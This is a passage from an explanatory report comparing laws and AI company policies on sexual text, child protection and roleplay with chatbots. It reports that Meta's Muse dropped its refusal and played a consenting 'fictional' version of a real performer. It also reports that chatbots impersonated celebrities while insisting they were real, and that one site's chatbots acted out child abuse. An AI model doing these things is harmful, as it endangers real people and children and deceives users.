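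Chisholm was right that a stated age cannot decide the matter alone, because an author could then make any description lawful by saying the character is eighteen. But the heroine of this book is an adult pretending to be a child, and its readers know that. The New South Wales definition has no separate wording for pretence, so the judge had to decide whether portraying an adult acting as a child "implied" a child, and another judge could reasonably have decided that it did not. Roleplay with a chatbot adds another level of pretence, because the user may be playing a character who is playing someone else. A Local Court decision binds no other court, but a company with users in New South Wales still can't safely rely on the age in a character's description.

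| Law | Does it cover writing? | Who counts as a child? | What does artistic merit do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, section 2256(8) | No | A real minor, or an image that could pass for one | Nothing |
| Canada, section 163.1 | Yes, if it advocates abuse or if a sexual description of it dominates | A person under 18, real or invented | May support a defence, unless the material poses an undue risk to minors |
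| New South Wales, section 91FB | Yes, if reasonable people would find it offensive | Someone who is, appears to be or is implied to be under 16 | Counts as one factor in judging offensiveness |

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counted

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British hotline that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it taken down. Between 1 June and 7 August 2025, its analysts confirmed 17 reports of AI-generated abuse images on one chatbot website. According to the foundation's *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025), the site at first appeared to offer ordinary characters, but visitors who arrived by a particular route found chatbots that would act out the sexual abuse of children. The images appeared when a user picked a character, and the user could generate more.

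Of the 17 reports, 16 (94%) mostly concerned images in Category C, the least severe of the three British categories, which covers sexual posing and nudity. In 14 (82%), the children shown appeared to be mainly between eleven and thirteen.

The foundation's action covered only the pictures. It called the scenarios "abhorrent", but every report it counted concerned imagery, it could have removed only imagery, and the two statutes it cited are about images. If the site's owners had deleted every picture and left the chatbots running, the count would have been zero. The Category C label therefore describes the pictures beside the characters, not the severity of the conversations, and some of the scenarios on offer went well beyond posing.

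The conversations may still be unlawful, since English obscenity law can apply to a private chat, as it did in *R v GS*. But that law depends on a text's likely effect on its readers, whereas an analyst can grade an image against a list.

### Should the law cover written characters?

Chatbots have strengthened the argument for covering text because they respond to what the user writes. In May 2025, attorneys general from 28 American states wrote to Meta that its assistant let adults "practice sexual grooming of children on an AI victim" (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). A chatbot user can try an approach, see how a simulated child responds, and try again with changes, which a reader of a novel cannot do. Someone can support a ban for this reason without believing that fiction corrupts its readers.

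Prosecutors also argue more broadly that written material normalises abuse and feeds a market, as the Crown did against Mastrosa. The evidence for this is weaker. The foundation cites research that viewing abuse images can normalise abuse, but applying that finding to text requires a further inference, and applying it to private text requires another. David Ley, the excluded expert in *Arthur*, thought such writing might help treat some people. Neither side has shown whether rehearsing abuse in text makes real abuse more likely. If it does, the case for covering chatbots is very strong, but if it mostly replaces abuse or has no effect, a ban punishes people for fantasies.

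One argument against applying these rules to characters in text is that the reasoning in *Ferber* does not apply where no child took part. Novels and memoirs about abuse are also common, and some of their authors are survivors, as Karen Fletcher of Red Rose Stories said she was. A broad law leaves such writers dependent on prosecutors' restraint, and prosecutors charged Godbout. Some courts give little weight to the defence that a text is imaginary. An Australian appeal court called it "irrelevant" whether the messages in one case described fantasies or real events, according to Mondaq.

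The worry about rehearsal and the worry about literature can lead to different rules. Rehearsal requires a character who responds, which a printed novel doesn't have. A legislature could target services that offer sexual conversation with a character presented as a child, as Texas has done with a clause on chatbots that imitate children, and leave books to obscenity law. Such a law would still cover some serious interactive fiction, but much less literature than the Canadian definition does. Companies can go further and ban all sexual roleplay involving minors, since a company's ban carries no criminal penalty and deprives only a few writers of one tool.

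### A living person in the script

A character made of words can also represent a real adult. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, prohibits publishing intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers "digital forgeries", which are AI-generated or altered pictures that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. Platforms must remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies to words only when someone uses them to threaten to publish a picture.

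James Strahler of Ohio was the first person sentenced under the Take It Down Act, receiving fifteen years in September 2026, as Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The sentence reflects much more than the new offence, which carries at most two years when the victim is an adult. According to Court Watch, Strahler had threatened numerous victims, and a grand jury had indicted him for cyberstalking, producing child abuse material and publishing forgeries.

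A sexual conversation with a chatbot that plays a real person contains no forgery as the Act defines the term. *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (Cole, 2026), published by 404 Media in November, describes one such conversation. Fans had told Vanniall, an adult performer based in New York, that they used chatbots to practise talking to her. She tested Muse, Meta's chatbot, by posing as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention.

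Muse at first refused to portray Vanniall as agreeing to anything sexual, writing in one reply, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." It later played a "fictional" version of her that Cole calls indistinguishable from the real one, and this character welcomed and escalated every advance. Vanniall had chosen the scenario because a fan had recently gripped her and started to pull her towards the bathrooms, stopping only when she threatened to call security.

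Muse gave a good reason for refusing, and it applied equally to the "fictional" version, because the label did not change whom the character represented. Mastrosa's defence similarly relied on a label, which the magistrate disregarded. Vanniall's objection was also about behaviour outside the chat. Cole (2026) reports in *Meta Grants More Freedom to Chatbots Than Sex Workers (with Vanniall)* that she told 404 Media that her schedule is public, that people know where she will be, and that the character never told the fan to stop. Cole also tested Muse and got a similar result.

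#### Defamation and distress

Defamation requires a false statement of fact about a person that reaches someone other than that person. Vanniall was the only person in her test conversation, so it would not qualify. A conversation with a real fan would meet the requirement of reaching someone else, but a fan who asks for make-believe presumably knows that the content is fiction. In *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), a federal appeals court threw out a large jury award to a former Miss Wyoming over a sexual story about a fictional Miss Wyoming, because no reasonable reader could have taken the events as fact.

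This defence is somewhat weaker for Muse than it was for a magazine, because Muse gave Vanniall a factual summary of her own career before the roleplay began. A fan who gets accurate biography and then invented consent from the same source within minutes may believe that the consent also reflects something about the real woman. The claim would be stronger still against a chatbot that insists it is the real person. Reuters found dozens of chatbots impersonating celebrities on Meta's platforms, many of which insisted they were the real person while making sexual advances, according to TechRound. Meta conceded that they should not have produced sexual content.

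Under *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), public figures also cannot recover for emotional distress caused by an outrageous parody unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or made with reckless disregard for the truth. The parody in that case was a fake advertisement in which a well-known preacher described incest with his mother. A private person, such as a user's former girlfriend, would have an easier claim.

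#### Harassment and likeness

Harassment and stalking laws generally require conduct directed at the victim, and a roleplay that stays on the user's screen is not directed at anyone. Sending the transcript to the person it portrays may be harassment, regardless of who wrote the words. So these laws would cover a fan who torments Vanniall with the text, but probably not one who studies it and then turns up at her convention.

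Likeness rights let people control the commercial use of their identity, and they suit a performer best because she sells her identity. New York lets a person sue over the use of a name or picture for advertising or trade, but its courts have generally treated fiction as neither. The state's separate law on sexually explicit fakes covers audiovisual works. Vanniall could argue that Muse offers her company as a service, which is much closer to trade than a novel about her. She had already complained that Meta makes money from a sexual chatbot while restricting real adults who do similar work. Her argument would be plausible, but to accept it, judges would have to extend the right further into storytelling than they usually have.

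An invented character may have better protection than a real person. The Wall Street Journal found Meta's chatbots using celebrity voices for romantic roleplay, including one as Princess Anna from *Frozen*. Disney then demanded that Meta stop misusing its intellectual property, TechSpot reports. Meta called the Journal's tests manipulative but changed some of its rules. Disney could point to its ownership of Anna, whereas Vanniall has no copyright in her own personality.

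A company's own rules could fill the gap, unless they too cover only pictures. The Integrity Institute (2026) told Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, in February that Meta's definition of "intimate" depended on visible nudity and sexual encounters and dated from before generative AI. A rule for text would have to depend on whether a reader would recognise a particular living person, whatever the character is called.

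Even a well-drafted right to complain would help only people who know what has happened. Vanniall found out because her fans told her. A teacher or former partner impersonated in a private chat will probably never learn of it, so only the service can stop the conversation.

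## What do the laws written for chatbots prohibit?

Outsiders rarely see private conversations with a chatbot, so legislatures have begun to put duties on the companies that run chatbots. Some of the new laws restrict what a chatbot may depict, whereas others restrict whom it may pretend to be or how it may behave towards a child even in non-sexual conversations.

### Age checks on pornographic websites

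Texas passed an age-check law for pornographic websites, H.B. 1181, in 2023, before it had any law on chatbots. The law requires a commercial website to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual material harmful to minors. The Free Speech Coalition, the trade association that won the 2002 case on virtual images, sued to stop it.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3. Justice Thomas reasoned that states may keep such material from children, as *Ginsberg* established, and that this power includes requiring proof of age. Because he considered the burden on adults incidental, he applied only intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law serve an important public interest and not burden speech much more than that interest needs. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that because the law burdened speech adults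 have a right to read, based on its content, Texas should have had to show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

The case did not involve chatbots. The Texas definition probably covers text, since it includes "descriptions" of sexual displays. But the one-third threshold is hard to apply to replies that do not exist until a user asks for them. A general assistant that mostly helps with recipes and tax forms would fall far below a third. A companion app could fall on either side, depending on whether a court counts chat segments or users, two measures that gave very different figures for AlienChat.

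Laws of this kind therefore apply to a site that mainly publishes explicit material and has added a chatbot, but not to most other chatbots. California has no such law. *California's New Child-Safety Laws* (Silverstein, 2026) explains that the state instead attaches age checks to particular product features, including companion chatbots.

### California's rule about pictures

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. This includes some general-purpose assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that companies may struggle to tell when repeated contact becomes "sustained".

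When an operator knows that a user is a minor, California law requires reasonable precautions against two kinds of chatbot output: "visual material" that shows sexually explicit conduct, and replies "directly stating that the minor should engage" in such conduct. The law takes its definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from section 2256 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which also defines child pornography.

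Most sexual text falls outside both parts of this clause. Suppose an operator knows that a user is fifteen, and its chatbot writes an explicit scene between two adult characters. The clause does not apply, however detailed the scene is, because the chatbot has produced nothing visual and has not told the user to do anything.

How the clause applies to roleplay is less clear. If a character urges the user's character to do something sexual, the operator could argue that the words were addressed to someone fictional, and that "directly" limits the clause to advice about the user's own life. A parent could reply that "you" meant the child, as it did in Darrin Miller's letter. The parent has the better argument when the child is chatting as themselves, but a weaker one when the child is playing a made-up adult.

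Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, proposed closing the gap with a new bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that the bill would have replaced "visual" with "facilitating the exchange of", so that the clause covered sexually explicit material in any form. It would also have removed the words "institute reasonable measures", making an operator liable for a prohibited reply even if it had taken precautions.

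Three industry groups objected that a single bad reply could then lead to a lawsuit, despite a company's safeguards and the "probabilistic nature of AI systems". SB 243 lets an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The committee's analyst answered that if companies faced that much liability, it would raise serious questions about whether their products were safe for minors. That answer is fair for services that fail often, but less fair for a service that fails once in a million replies. Dropping "visual" and dropping "reasonable measures" were separate choices, so the objection to strict liability is not a reason to leave text out.

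### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Its text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the clause about visual material. An operator that allows children must instead take reasonable measures to prevent a longer list of behaviour. Three items on the list concern sex or romance:

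- engaging in "obscene matter or sexual abuse material" with a child user;
- depicting the child or anyone else engaging in such matter, including in a sexual deepfake;
- "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child".

The law now covers text, but the standard for obscenity is high. Its definition of "obscene matter" comes from section 311 of California's Penal Code, a version of the *Miller* test for adults. California also has a lower standard for matter harmful to minors, but the legislature did not use it here. The scene between the baker and the ferryman would probably not be obscene, so the first item would not stop a chatbot from writing it for a fifteen-year-old. The operator must also reduce foreseeable risks of severe psychological harm, but it would be hard to show such a risk from one scene.

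The romance clause applies even to text that isn't sexually explicit. A character who tells a fifteen-year-old user that she is falling in love with him has simulated romantic interest. Adam's Law may therefore forbid a chaste love letter to the user while permitting an explicit story about other people. That makes sense if the main danger is a child's attachment to the chatbot, which many of the law's other clauses address, but many parents would probably expect the law to forbid both.

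Some rules apply to the conversation as a whole. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child may use an operator's chatbots for no more than one hour per session and two hours per day, and the chatbots may not carry earlier conversations into later ones. For users sixteen and over, an operator that offers such memory by default must guard against "degradation" of its safety measures. The law suggests limits on "multiturn conversations" as one way to do this, evidently because safeguards that work early in a conversation can fail later.

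An operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a phone's operating system will send an app the user's age bracket, and the developer is then treated as knowing it. Operators of chatbots on the web will have to follow the attorney general's forthcoming rules, which in their proposed form do not accept a user's own statement of age. An operator that keeps children out has almost no other duties under the law. An adult romance app can therefore continue as before if it checks ages. Otherwise, its characters may not express romantic interest in anyone.

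The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its list of prohibited behaviour applies only from 1 July. SB 243's rule on sexual material for minors therefore appears to lapse six months before its replacement begins.

Newsom had rejected a stricter approach a year earlier. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of sexually explicit interactions with them. In his veto message, he worried that this could amount to a total ban for minors, which was a reasonable concern because almost any general model can produce such text under some prompt. CalMatters reported that Adam's Law had wider support, including from OpenAI. *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Kandi Parsons, a lawyer, who said that companies generally prefer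 everyone to work under the same rules, but that stricter AI laws would draw First Amendment challenges.

### Texas and the child character

Texas regulates the character a chatbot plays. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149), in effect since 1 January 2026, prohibits intentionally developing or distributing an AI system "that engages in text-based conversations that simulate or describe sexual conduct" while "impersonating or imitating a child younger than 18 years of age". The ban does not depend on who the user is, so an operator can break it even when everyone involved is an adult and the child is fictional.

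The word "while" limits the rule to a system that speaks as the child. A chatbot that narrates a story about a child in the third person is not imitating one, so obscenity law still governs its text. "Text-based" may also exclude a chatbot that speaks aloud, though a court could reason that the model generates text before software converts it to speech.

An earlier version, a Texas Legislature floor amendment, covered any system "capable of engaging" in these conversations. That would have included most general-purpose models, because some user might get past their safeguards. The final wording covers only a system that "engages in" such conversations. It does not specify how many conversations are enough, or whether the developer must have intended the imitation as well as the release of the system.

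The second question is less pressing because, under the act, a company is not liable if "another person uses the artificial intelligence system" in a prohibited way. This defence is sensible for a general assistant whose user spent an hour evading its rules. But every roleplay has a user, so the operator of a site that advertises child characters might claim the same defence. A court should reject that claim, because the operator chose the characters before any user arrived.

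Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and can sue only if a company fails to fix a violation within 60 days. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not, with further daily penalties if the violation continues.

The free-speech objection to this rule is serious because the rule is not limited to obscene text, and words are further removed from any real child than the virtual images protected by *Ashcroft*. Texas could reply that the rule is aimed at adults rehearsing abuse and does not cover novels. A clause in the act also forbids reading it to impose requirements that harm free speech. A judge could use that clause to limit the rule to obscene conversations. The rule would then survive a challenge, but it would add little to obscenity law except a duty on developers.

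### New York's twelve features

New York's law regulates the way a chatbot relates to its user. Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors:

- presenting itself as a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions (a);
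- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them (b);
- offering personal opinions or emotional appeals (c);
- flattery or sycophancy (d);
- raising the user's emotions without being asked (e);
- using personal or health information from a previous session or from more than twelve hours earlier (f);
- deceiving minors about its mechanical nature (g);
- other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general adds them by regulation (h);
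- promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse (i);
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help (j);
- putting user engagement ahead of safety guardrails (k);
- outputs that "are, describe, or facilitate" sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material (l).

Only the last of these is about sex. If a fifteen-year-old were talking to Marta the innkeeper, the roleplay would break the law long before the scene by the lamp. Mentioning her late husband presents her as a human character, which clause (a) forbids even though she is fictional. If she remembered the next evening that the user had been unhappy at school, that would violate clause (f) as well.

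The ban also covers adults whose age the operator has not verified. An operator may offer these features only if it does not know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to establish that the user is not one. A user's claim to be an adult is not enough to establish this, but a claim to be a minor is enough for the ban to apply. *New York Restricts AI Chatbot Features for Minors Beginning January 1, 2027* (Silverstein, 2026) explains that the law applies to users physically in New York, wherever the operator is based, and that it can cover roleplay tools and general-purpose chatbots. An adult in New York who declines an age check will not be able to talk to Marta.

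Clause (l) clearly covers text because it uses the word "describe". However, it takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from section 2256(2)(B) of Title 18, which Congress wrote for computer-generated images. Part of that definition requires conduct to be "graphic", which federal law defines by what a viewer can observe of a person's body. The law does not say how to apply that test to text, so a judge would have to decide. A passage would probably count as graphic if a picture of what it describes would.

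#### How many violations are in one conversation?

The attorney general may seek up to $25,000 per violation, and the law covers features that operate "at any point" in an interaction. It does not define a violation, so a judge may have to decide what counts as one. If Marta speaks in twenty of the forty messages, the maximum is $500,000 if each of those messages is a violation, but $25,000 if providing her to one user is a single violation.

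#### The objections to the law

The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* criticised an earlier version of the bill for covering every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface, including homework tutors, and for banning helpful behaviour. The final version exempts customer service, internal business use and tools for research or technical help. Customer-service and research tools qualify only if they cannot discuss anything else, so a tutor that can also discuss football is still covered.

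Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from a children's advocacy group, defends the bill as a way to stop chatbots from simulating companionship with children. That is a good reason to restrict a character who claims to need the user and asks them to keep a secret. But clause (a) also forbids a twelve-year-old from interviewing a make-believe pirate who is afraid of the sea, and preventing simulated companionship is a poor reason to forbid that.

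*Paxton* will not help the state much in defending clause (a), because that ruling depended on children having no right to material that is obscene for them. Stories about pirates are material children have a right to, and under *Brown* a story keeps that protection when it is interactive. Even clause (l) goes further than *Ginsberg*, because it makes no exception for serious value. A chatbot could violate it by summarising an explicit passage from a novel assigned at school for a seventeen-year-old.

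New York's best reply is that it regulates a product's design rather than the ideas the product expresses, the distinction Judge Conway drew in the Character.AI lawsuit. This argument works well for the limits on memory and the clause on engagement, but badly for clauses that prohibit particular statements, such as personal opinions.

Several clauses are also vague. Operators will disagree about when praise becomes flattery, and the law measures deception partly by its effect on "credulous and unthinking minors", a standard that recalls the susceptible reader in *Hicklin*. Rules from the attorney general could clarify these terms, but they would be less able to fix clause (f), which would prevent a chatbot from using what a child said yesterday about harming themselves. California avoided this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its restriction on memory.

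### The GUARD Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal GUARD Act in October 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed it as of early December 2026. As introduced, the bill would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and would bar minors from AI companions. It would also make it a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $100,000, to make a chatbot available while knowing of, or recklessly disregarding, a risk that it will encourage minors to engage in, describe or simulate sexually explicit conduct.

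The words "describe" and "simulate" would extend the bill to roleplay that SB 243 leaves out. A chatbot that asked a child to continue an explicit scene would be encouraging the child to describe such conduct, even if it never suggested doing anything in real life. But a chatbot that wrote the scene without asking the child to do anything might still fall outside the offence, because the bill focuses on what the child is encouraged to do.

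Opponents can fairly object to the word "risk". Every model that can write about sex poses some risk of this kind, and only a developer that tests its model will have a record of how large the risk is. Supporters could reply that recklessness means ignoring a serious and unjustified risk, so a company that tested its model and acted on the results should be safe from liability. Congress could remove the doubt by writing "substantial risk" into the bill.

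### Britain's exemption for text

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that publish pornography to use highly effective age checks, but it exempts pornographic content that consists only of text. The exemption still applies if the text comes with an emoji or a non-pornographic GIF. An explicit scene with Marta would therefore not require an age check under these duties, even with a lamp emoji beside it, but an explicit picture of her added by the service would.

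The same exemption applies to the Act's duty to keep children away from pornography that other users post. The exemption makes sense for a library of erotic fiction, and Parliament may have had written stories in mind. It also covers a chatbot that answers a child in the first person, although such a chatbot is not much like a library.

The Act also requires services to deal with illegal content, which can include text. Its list of child-abuse offences includes publishing an obscene article that encourages certain sexual offences against children, and *R v GS* established that a chat with one person can be a publication. But these duties apply only to certain services. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the Act covers a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share content,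 but not a standalone chatbot that does neither. Two chatbots that pose the same risk can therefore have different obligations. For example, in 2026 Ofcom, the online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to close this gap. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use that power. The consultation runs until 26 January 2027, and the government plans to bring regulations to Parliament later that year. Companies in scope would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom could fine companies that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

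The online safety minister, Ian Murray, said that parents should not have to wonder what a chatbot is saying to their child "behind a closed door". The proposals would address only part of that concern, because they cover illegal content and much sexual text is legal. Even the English offence of sexual communication with a child requires an adult who acts for sexual gratification. A prosecutor could not prove that a chatbot met this requirement, and would struggle to prove that a company seeking subscriptions did. Unless Parliament also changes the exemption for text, a standalone chatbot could comply with the new duties and still write explicit scenes for a fifteen-year-old.

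### China's rules on human-like services

China already punished explicit chatbot text as a crime, as in the case of the AlienChat developers. Its interim measures on human-like interactive services, in force since 15 July 2026, add rules about the relationship between the user and the service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users through text, images, sound or video.

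Besides obscene content, the draft prohibited emotional manipulation and barred providers from designing services to create dependence or replace human contact. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and it required a human to take over if a user threatened suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would have to undergo a security assessment.

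For a companion app that already avoids explicit text, these rules matter more than obscenity law. A character can comply with obscenity rules by changing the subject when a conversation turns sexual, but the app may still depend on users who talk to the character for four hours every night. The draft would require the provider to interrupt those users and to avoid designing the character to keep them talking.

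China's ban on aiming to replace human contact is vague, since any companion chatbot may replace it for a lonely person. A defender could answer that the rule concerns the provider's goals, and that internal targets for time spent in the app are good evidence of those goals. But a Chinese company that finds the wording too broad can't ask a court to strike it down on free-speech grounds, so in practice the regulator will decide what it means.

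### The laws compared

| Law | Does it cover sexual text? | Unit of assessment | Who is protected? | Who has the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas H.B. 1181, upheld in *Paxton* | Probably, if harmful to minors | The website, by the share of its material | Minors | Commercial websites |
| California SB 243, rules for minors until the end of 2026 | Only statements that the minor should engage in sexual conduct | One statement or picture | Users known to be minors | Operators of companion chatbots |
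| California Adam's Law, main duties from July 2027 | Yes, if obscene or if it simulates romantic interest in the child | The work as a whole for obscenity; any expression of romantic interest | Users under 18, or all users if the operator does not check ages | Operators of companion chatbots |
| Texas HB 149 | Yes, if the system imitates a child | A system that engages in such conversations | No particular user | Developers and distributors |
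| New York S9051B, from January 2027 | Yes | Any point in an interaction, with limits on memory between sessions | Everyone not shown to be an adult | Operators of most conversational AI |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Yes, if it encourages a minor to engage in, describe or simulate sexual conduct | The chatbot and the risk it poses | Minors | Anyone who designs, develops or offers a chatbot |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Exempt from age checks for pornography; covered if illegal and the service is in scope | The item of content and the service's systems | Children for pornography; all users for illegal content | Service providers, with more chatbots likely to be added |
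| China's 2026 measures, as drafted | Yes, if obscene | The content and the user's continuing relationship with the service | All users, with extra rules for minors | Providers of human-like services |

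## What do AI companies' policies say about sexual text and roleplay?

The laws written for chatbots mostly protect children, and obscenity law rarely applies to consensual scenes between adults. The company that runs a chatbot therefore largely decides what an adult may write with it. A company's usage policy sets out what people may do with its models, and those who break it can lose access. Some companies also publish a description of what the model should write. OpenAI publishes both, and they set different limits on sexual content.

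### OpenAI's two sets of rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content", sexualising children, exposing minors to sexual content, or "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". They contain no clause on sexual writing about consenting adults, so a user does not break them just by asking for an explicit scene between Marta the innkeeper and her guest. But the policies separately forbid circumventing OpenAI's safeguards, so a user who works around a refusal to write that scene could break them.

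The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, is stricter. In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) sorted unwanted content into three tiers:

- Prohibited content, which a model should never produce. The only example is sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real".
- Restricted content, such as dangerous instructions and private data. A model may translate or summarise it if the user supplies it, but may not add to it.
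- Sensitive content, which includes erotica and gore. A model may produce it only in suitable contexts.

The tiers date from February 2025, as *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of that version, shows. When OpenAI introduced them, it said that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, treated this as a notable change from an earlier ban on all sexual content. The statement is easy to misread because "prohibited" is the name of the top tier, and erotica, which is in a lower tier, is still barred by default.

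Under the October 2025 wording, a model should not produce erotica or depict illegal or non-consensual sex, "except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". The rule covers text, audio and images.

Each rule also has a level of authority. The ban on sexual content involving minors is at the "root" level, so nobody can override it in a conversation. The erotica rule is one step lower, at the "system" level. OpenAI can change a rule at that level by adding its own message to a conversation, but developers and users cannot. OpenAI calls what most people know as a system prompt a "developer message", and it ranks below the erotica rule. A developer who builds Marta's inn on an OpenAI model therefore can't enable explicit scenes by writing in that prompt that the service is for adults.

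OpenAI illustrated the rule with a request for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The approved reply declines to be explicit and offers a non-graphic story instead, while the rejected reply is explicit. Both stories open with the same sentence, and a bracketed note then describes the rest, so the example does not show where a steamy story becomes explicit. It does show that fiction is not automatically an "artistic" context, because the explicit story still breaks the rule.

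Models may also translate, summarise or correct explicit text that a user supplies. OpenAI reasoned that a person who already has a text gains little more from a translation. This permission helps a novelist who wants the grammar of a finished love scene checked, but not a user in a roleplay, because the model writes new material in every reply.

The permission does not cover sexual content involving minors. A model may discuss abuse factually and without graphic detail, including in a personal account. Read literally, though, the rule would stop a model from correcting the spelling in a survivor's memoir that describes abuse graphically.

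### The version of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new Model Spec organised around five values. The foundational value is being faithful to what people intend, and the other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people choose for themselves, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also retired much of its detailed style guidance.

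The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old. He found the red lines unchanged, including the one against using the models for child abuse, which covers making abuse material. The ranking of instructions was also fundamentally the same. Overall, he considered the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice, which makes a large change to the erotica rule unlikely.

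OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on context that affects roleplay continuing over several days. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a model should not treat a request made in one setting as a lasting preference unless the user describes it as one. If a user asked for a love scene at Marta's inn on Monday, the model should not steer Thursday's story in the same direction. Preferences inferred from earlier conversations can never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, so a remembered taste for sexually explicit scenes could not loosen a system-level rule.

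### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

Users had been asking for more freedom since OpenAI released the first Model Spec in May 2024. In later versions, the company acknowledged that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode". In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December.

OpenAI was more cautious in the Model Spec it published later that month. It wrote that it was still "exploring" how to allow erotica in age-appropriate contexts, and it kept the existing rule. That rule barred erotica only at the system level, so OpenAI could have lifted the bar for verified adults with a message of its own, without redesigning its rules. It gave a user's age as an example of why it might vary rules at that level.

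OpenAI did not launch in December as planned. The plan covered only text, and OpenAI shelved it in March 2026 because of technical difficulty and worries about users' emotional attachment and minors getting access.

Limiting the mode to text made legal sense. It would have kept OpenAI clear of the federal offences that apply only to a "visual depiction", and of sexual deepfakes, which the company had said it would not permit in any mode. But the restriction did little to address concerns about attachment and minors. A user can become attached to a text-only character, and a fifteen-year-old who passes for an adult can read an explicit scene as easily as look at one.

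Part of the technical difficulty is that a model trained to avoid nearly all erotica has to learn to write some of it, while still refusing scenes that involve minors or a real person's likeness. It has to keep refusing those scenes even 200 turns into a story.

### Rules for teenagers

OpenAI's rules for users aged 13 to 17 are the ones that address roleplay most directly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company added Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec on 18 December 2025, under which a model should refuse "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay" with a teenager. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* summarises the rule as a ban on first-person romantic or sexual roleplay, even if the prompt is fictional, historical or educational.

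Unlike the erotica rule, the roleplay rule covers romance as well as sex, and it depends on whether the model is speaking as a character. Suppose a fifteen-year-old learning Juliet's part for a school play asks ChatGPT to improvise as Romeo in modern English. The model should decline because this would be first-person romantic roleplay, even though the exchange would be chaste and educational. The rule would not apply if the same student asked for a short, non-graphic story about two teenagers who fall in love at a party.

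California's Adam's Law draws a similar distinction by forbidding chatbots to simulate romantic interest in a child. The reasoning behind both is that a character who declares love to "you" may affect a teenager more than a narrator describing two other people. That is a good reason, but it applies less well to the student rehearsing Juliet, who knows the lines she hears come from a play. OpenAI seems to have accepted a few bad refusals so that users can't get around the rule by saying a conversation is homework.

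In August 2026 OpenAI went further and launched a separate teen version of ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that in this version the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. The limit on feelings is narrower than the one in New York's law because it covers only what the model implies about itself. A model playing a pirate who is afraid of the sea would probably comply with OpenAI's rule but not New York's.

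In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published by Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky point to a conflict between the product's ban on certain statements and its settings, which let teenagers choose a "friendly" style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. A warm voice may affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model is told to disclaim, so the ban can't by itself prevent attachment. Torney and Radesky also ask how often OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age.

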